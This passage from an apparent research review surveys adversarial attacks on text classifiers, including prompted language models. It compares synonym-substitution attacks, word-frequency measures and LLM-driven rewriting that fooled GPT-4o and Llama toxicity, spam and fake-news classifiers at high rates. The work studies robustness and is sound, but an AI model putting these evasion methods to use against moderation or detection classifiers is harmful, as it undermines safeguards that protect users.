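The attack's wide choice of substitutions also contributes to the high rate for Llama 3. IMDb reviews are much longer than SST-2 sentences, and the attack accepts any WordNet synonym, including those for the wrong sense of a word. The choice of attack can make a similar difference even against BERT. *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025) reports that TextFooler succeeded on 64% to 67% of texts from one dataset, while A2T succeeded on 19% to 33%. CEAttack's rates against Llama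 3 are close to A2T's range.

An attacker can also choose substitutions using classifiers other than the target. In *SEP-Attack*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) choose synonyms that lower the combined confidence of several substitute models. They first change more words than the limit allows, then undo the least useful changes. They report higher success than earlier attacks of this kind, in tests that included commercial services and large language models. This suggests that some substitutions exploit weaknesses common to several classifiers, but the results don't show which word properties are involved.

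There is still little evidence on language-model classifiers. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (Bouri and Saoud, 2025) mentions that they are vulnerable but tests its defence only on older kinds of network and on S4, a newer design for processing sequences. Llama 3, Mistral 7B and the version of GPT-4o that Formento and colleagues attacked all date from 2024, so these rates may not apply to current models.

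### Word frequency without a training set

Researchers can count how often a word occurs in the labelled reviews used to train a BERT film-review classifier. A prompted model has no comparable set, because its developers trained it on a vast general collection of texts, which they often keep private and most of which carry no class labels. A word's association with a class is therefore as hard to define as its frequency. A researcher could still count words in positive and negative SST-2 sentences, but the counts would show how reviewers use a word, not what the model learned about it.

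The usual substitute is a word's frequency in large public collections of text, often expressed as a Zipf value:

Zipf value = log₁₀(occurrences per million words) + 3.

A word that occurs once per million words has a value of 3, and each additional point means the word is ten times as common. One point equals a difference of 2.3 in the natural logarithms that Mozes and colleagues use.

Lu, Z.L. and colleagues (2026), in *Adam's Law*, extend this to whole texts by taking the geometric mean of the word frequencies:

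f(X) = [f(w₁) × f(w₂) × … × f(w_K)]^(1/K).

A text's frequency is the geometric mean of its words' frequencies, so replacing one word of a ten-word text with a word 100 times rarer lowers it by a factor of 100^(1/10), or about 1.6. The geometric mean keeps very common words from dominating the result, as they do in the raw averages in *Less is More*. The method can also include having the model continue the texts and counting the words in its output, which gives a rough estimate of how often the model itself uses each word but takes many more queries.

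A third substitute measure is the probability that a language model gives a word based on the words before it. This depends on context, so even a common word such as "heed" gets a low probability where it doesn't fit. A low probability can therefore reflect rarity, poor fit or both, and an experiment on rare synonyms would need to separate the two.

*FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) compares the public counts with these probabilities. White and Arase made pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, using common, rare or very rare words, and checked which sentence each model assigned the higher probability. Between the most common and the rarest words, the log probability per word fell by 2.58 on average, which makes each word about 13 times less probable if the logarithms are natural. Public counts therefore seem a reasonable guide to how unexpected a word is to a model, even when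 the model's training data are unknown.

The models' choices changed much less. The share of pairs in which they preferred the grammatical sentence was only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points lower with very rare words than with common ones. The largest drops came in pairs that required knowledge of a particular word. For example, judging "a bhikkhuni edifies herself" requires knowing that a bhikkhuni is a Buddhist nun. Sentiment also often depends on the meaning of a particular word, so rare synonyms might harm sentiment classification more than the small average drop suggests. But White and Arase did not test classification or search for damaging words.

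*Adam's Law* found a larger effect on school mathematics problems. Llama 3.3 answered 88.8% correctly when the wording was common and 80.5% when it was rare, and the accuracy of DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini also fell by about 8 points. Three annotators had agreed that the common and rare versions meant the same thing. However, the instructions for the rare versions were to use "more complex words", and the rewriting could alter whole sentences, so the loss can't be attributed to rarity alone.

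### Synonyms from a language model

A language model can also supply the replacement words. Formento and colleagues tested an earlier attack, Self-Fool Word Sub, which prompts the victim model itself to replace words with synonyms and makes up to 20 attempts. They compared it with CEAttack and TextHoaxer, which both use counter-fitted embeddings. The table gives results on SST-2, with average GPT-2 perplexity before and after successful attacks.

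| Attack | Llama 3: success | Llama 3: perplexity | Mistral: success | Mistral: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Fool Word Sub | 2.2% | 74 → 83 | 3.6% | 79 → 92 |
| CEAttack | 19.7% | 70 → 111 | 17.9% | 62 → 96 |
| TextHoaxer | 8.4% | 77 → 113 | 16.1% | 63 → 85 |

Perplexity rose by 12% to 16% with the model's own synonyms and by 35% to 59% with those from the embeddings, so the model's choices seem more natural. They were not measurably closer in meaning, since the average sentence similarity was 0.87 for Self-Fool Word Sub and between 0.88 and 0.90 for the other two. These figures cover only successful attacks, and Self-Fool Word Sub had about ten successes against Llama 3 and 16 against Mistral.

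Self-Fool Word Sub has no confidence score to indicate which swaps bring the text closer to a label change, so its low success rate doesn't show that natural synonyms are harmless. A fairer test would use the language model's synonyms as the candidate set in CEAttack's search.

The results for Self-Fool and the other attacks don't include word frequencies, so they can't show whether a language model proposes more common words than a thesaurus does. The answer probably depends on the prompt. For their mathematics problems, Lu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write ten versions of each sentence with common words and ten with rarer ones. They kept the most common and the rarest version only if all three annotators were sure that both meant the same as the original. Of the 1,319 problems, 738 (56%) passed. The standard was strict, but the result shows that rewriting by a language model does not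 guarantee the same meaning either.

Two recent papers have returned to older methods. *ZeroGAR* (2026), a benchmark for graph models that classify linked texts, adds TextFooler, PWWS and two other attacks because replacements by a language model may be too noticeable. *HQA-VLAttack* (2026), an attack on models that combine images and text, uses counter-fitted embeddings because masked language models can propose words with a different meaning. Neither choice is a measured comparison of language models with older sources of replacements.

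### Rewriting whole texts

Language models are much more effective attackers when they can rewrite a text and learn from failed attempts. *From Insight to Exploit* tested this on GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, prompted to classify spam, hate speech, toxic comments and fake news. One model explained the classifier's decision, another turned the explanation into instructions, and a third rewrote the text. On the toxic comment task, the rewrites fooled GPT-4o on 75% of the texts and Llama on 86%. PromptAttack, an older method that combines synonym swaps with typing errors and unguided paraphrases, fooled neither classifier on any text in that task and succeeded on at most 1.2% of the texts in the other tasks.

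Some rewrites in that study left out much of the original content. A simpler version of the attack often returned only short fragments of spam messages, yet Llama still gave them high similarity scores.

Pfründer and colleagues checked meaning more strictly in their 2026 experiment, in which people and Llama 3.3 tried to fool a classifier. The classifier was ModernBERT, a recent relative of BERT, trained on 4,542 true and invented personal stories. Both attackers had to preserve the meaning and stay within 20 words of the original length. The rewrites were then rated from 1 to 5 by 349 readers, who compared them with a three-sentence summary of the original. This catches major changes to the story but can miss changes to details that the summary left out.

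To see what the attackers had changed, Pfründer and colleagues computed change scores. A change score is the value of a linguistic measure in the rewritten story minus its value in the original. The "reality monitoring" score reflects the sensory and contextual detail that psychologists expect in memories of real events. The table gives the average changes.

| Measure | People: true to invented | People: invented to true | Llama: true to invented | Llama: invented to true |
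|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality monitoring | −2.96 | +0.81 | +2.57 | +2.26 |
| Words about thinking | +1.93 | −0.91 | −2.32 | −1.36 |
| Reading grade level | +1.95 | +4.03 | +8.95 | +7.13 |

People raised or lowered the first two measures depending on the goal, while Llama moved each measure in the same direction for both goals. This fits Llama's results, since it often succeeded at making invented stories look true but almost never succeeded at making true stories look invented. Llama also made the stories much harder to read. The differences between the attackers' strategies were statistically significant but small, accounting for 2% to 4% of the variation in each measure.

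Pfründer and colleagues also asked Llama to paraphrase the stories without mentioning deception. After a single plain paraphrase, the classifier labeled 35.4% of the invented stories as true, compared with 53.8% after the first attempt when they instructed Llama to mislead the classifier. Plain paraphrasing thus achieved about two-thirds of the first-attempt success rate, and it serves as a baseline much as random synonyms do for word-substitution attacks.

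The experiment tested paraphrases on a single classifier, so it can't show which individual words flip a decision. It does suggest that a classifier can associate a language model's usual wording with one class. If the same is true of the single-word replacements the model proposes, they may work well against texts of one class and poorly against texts of the other.
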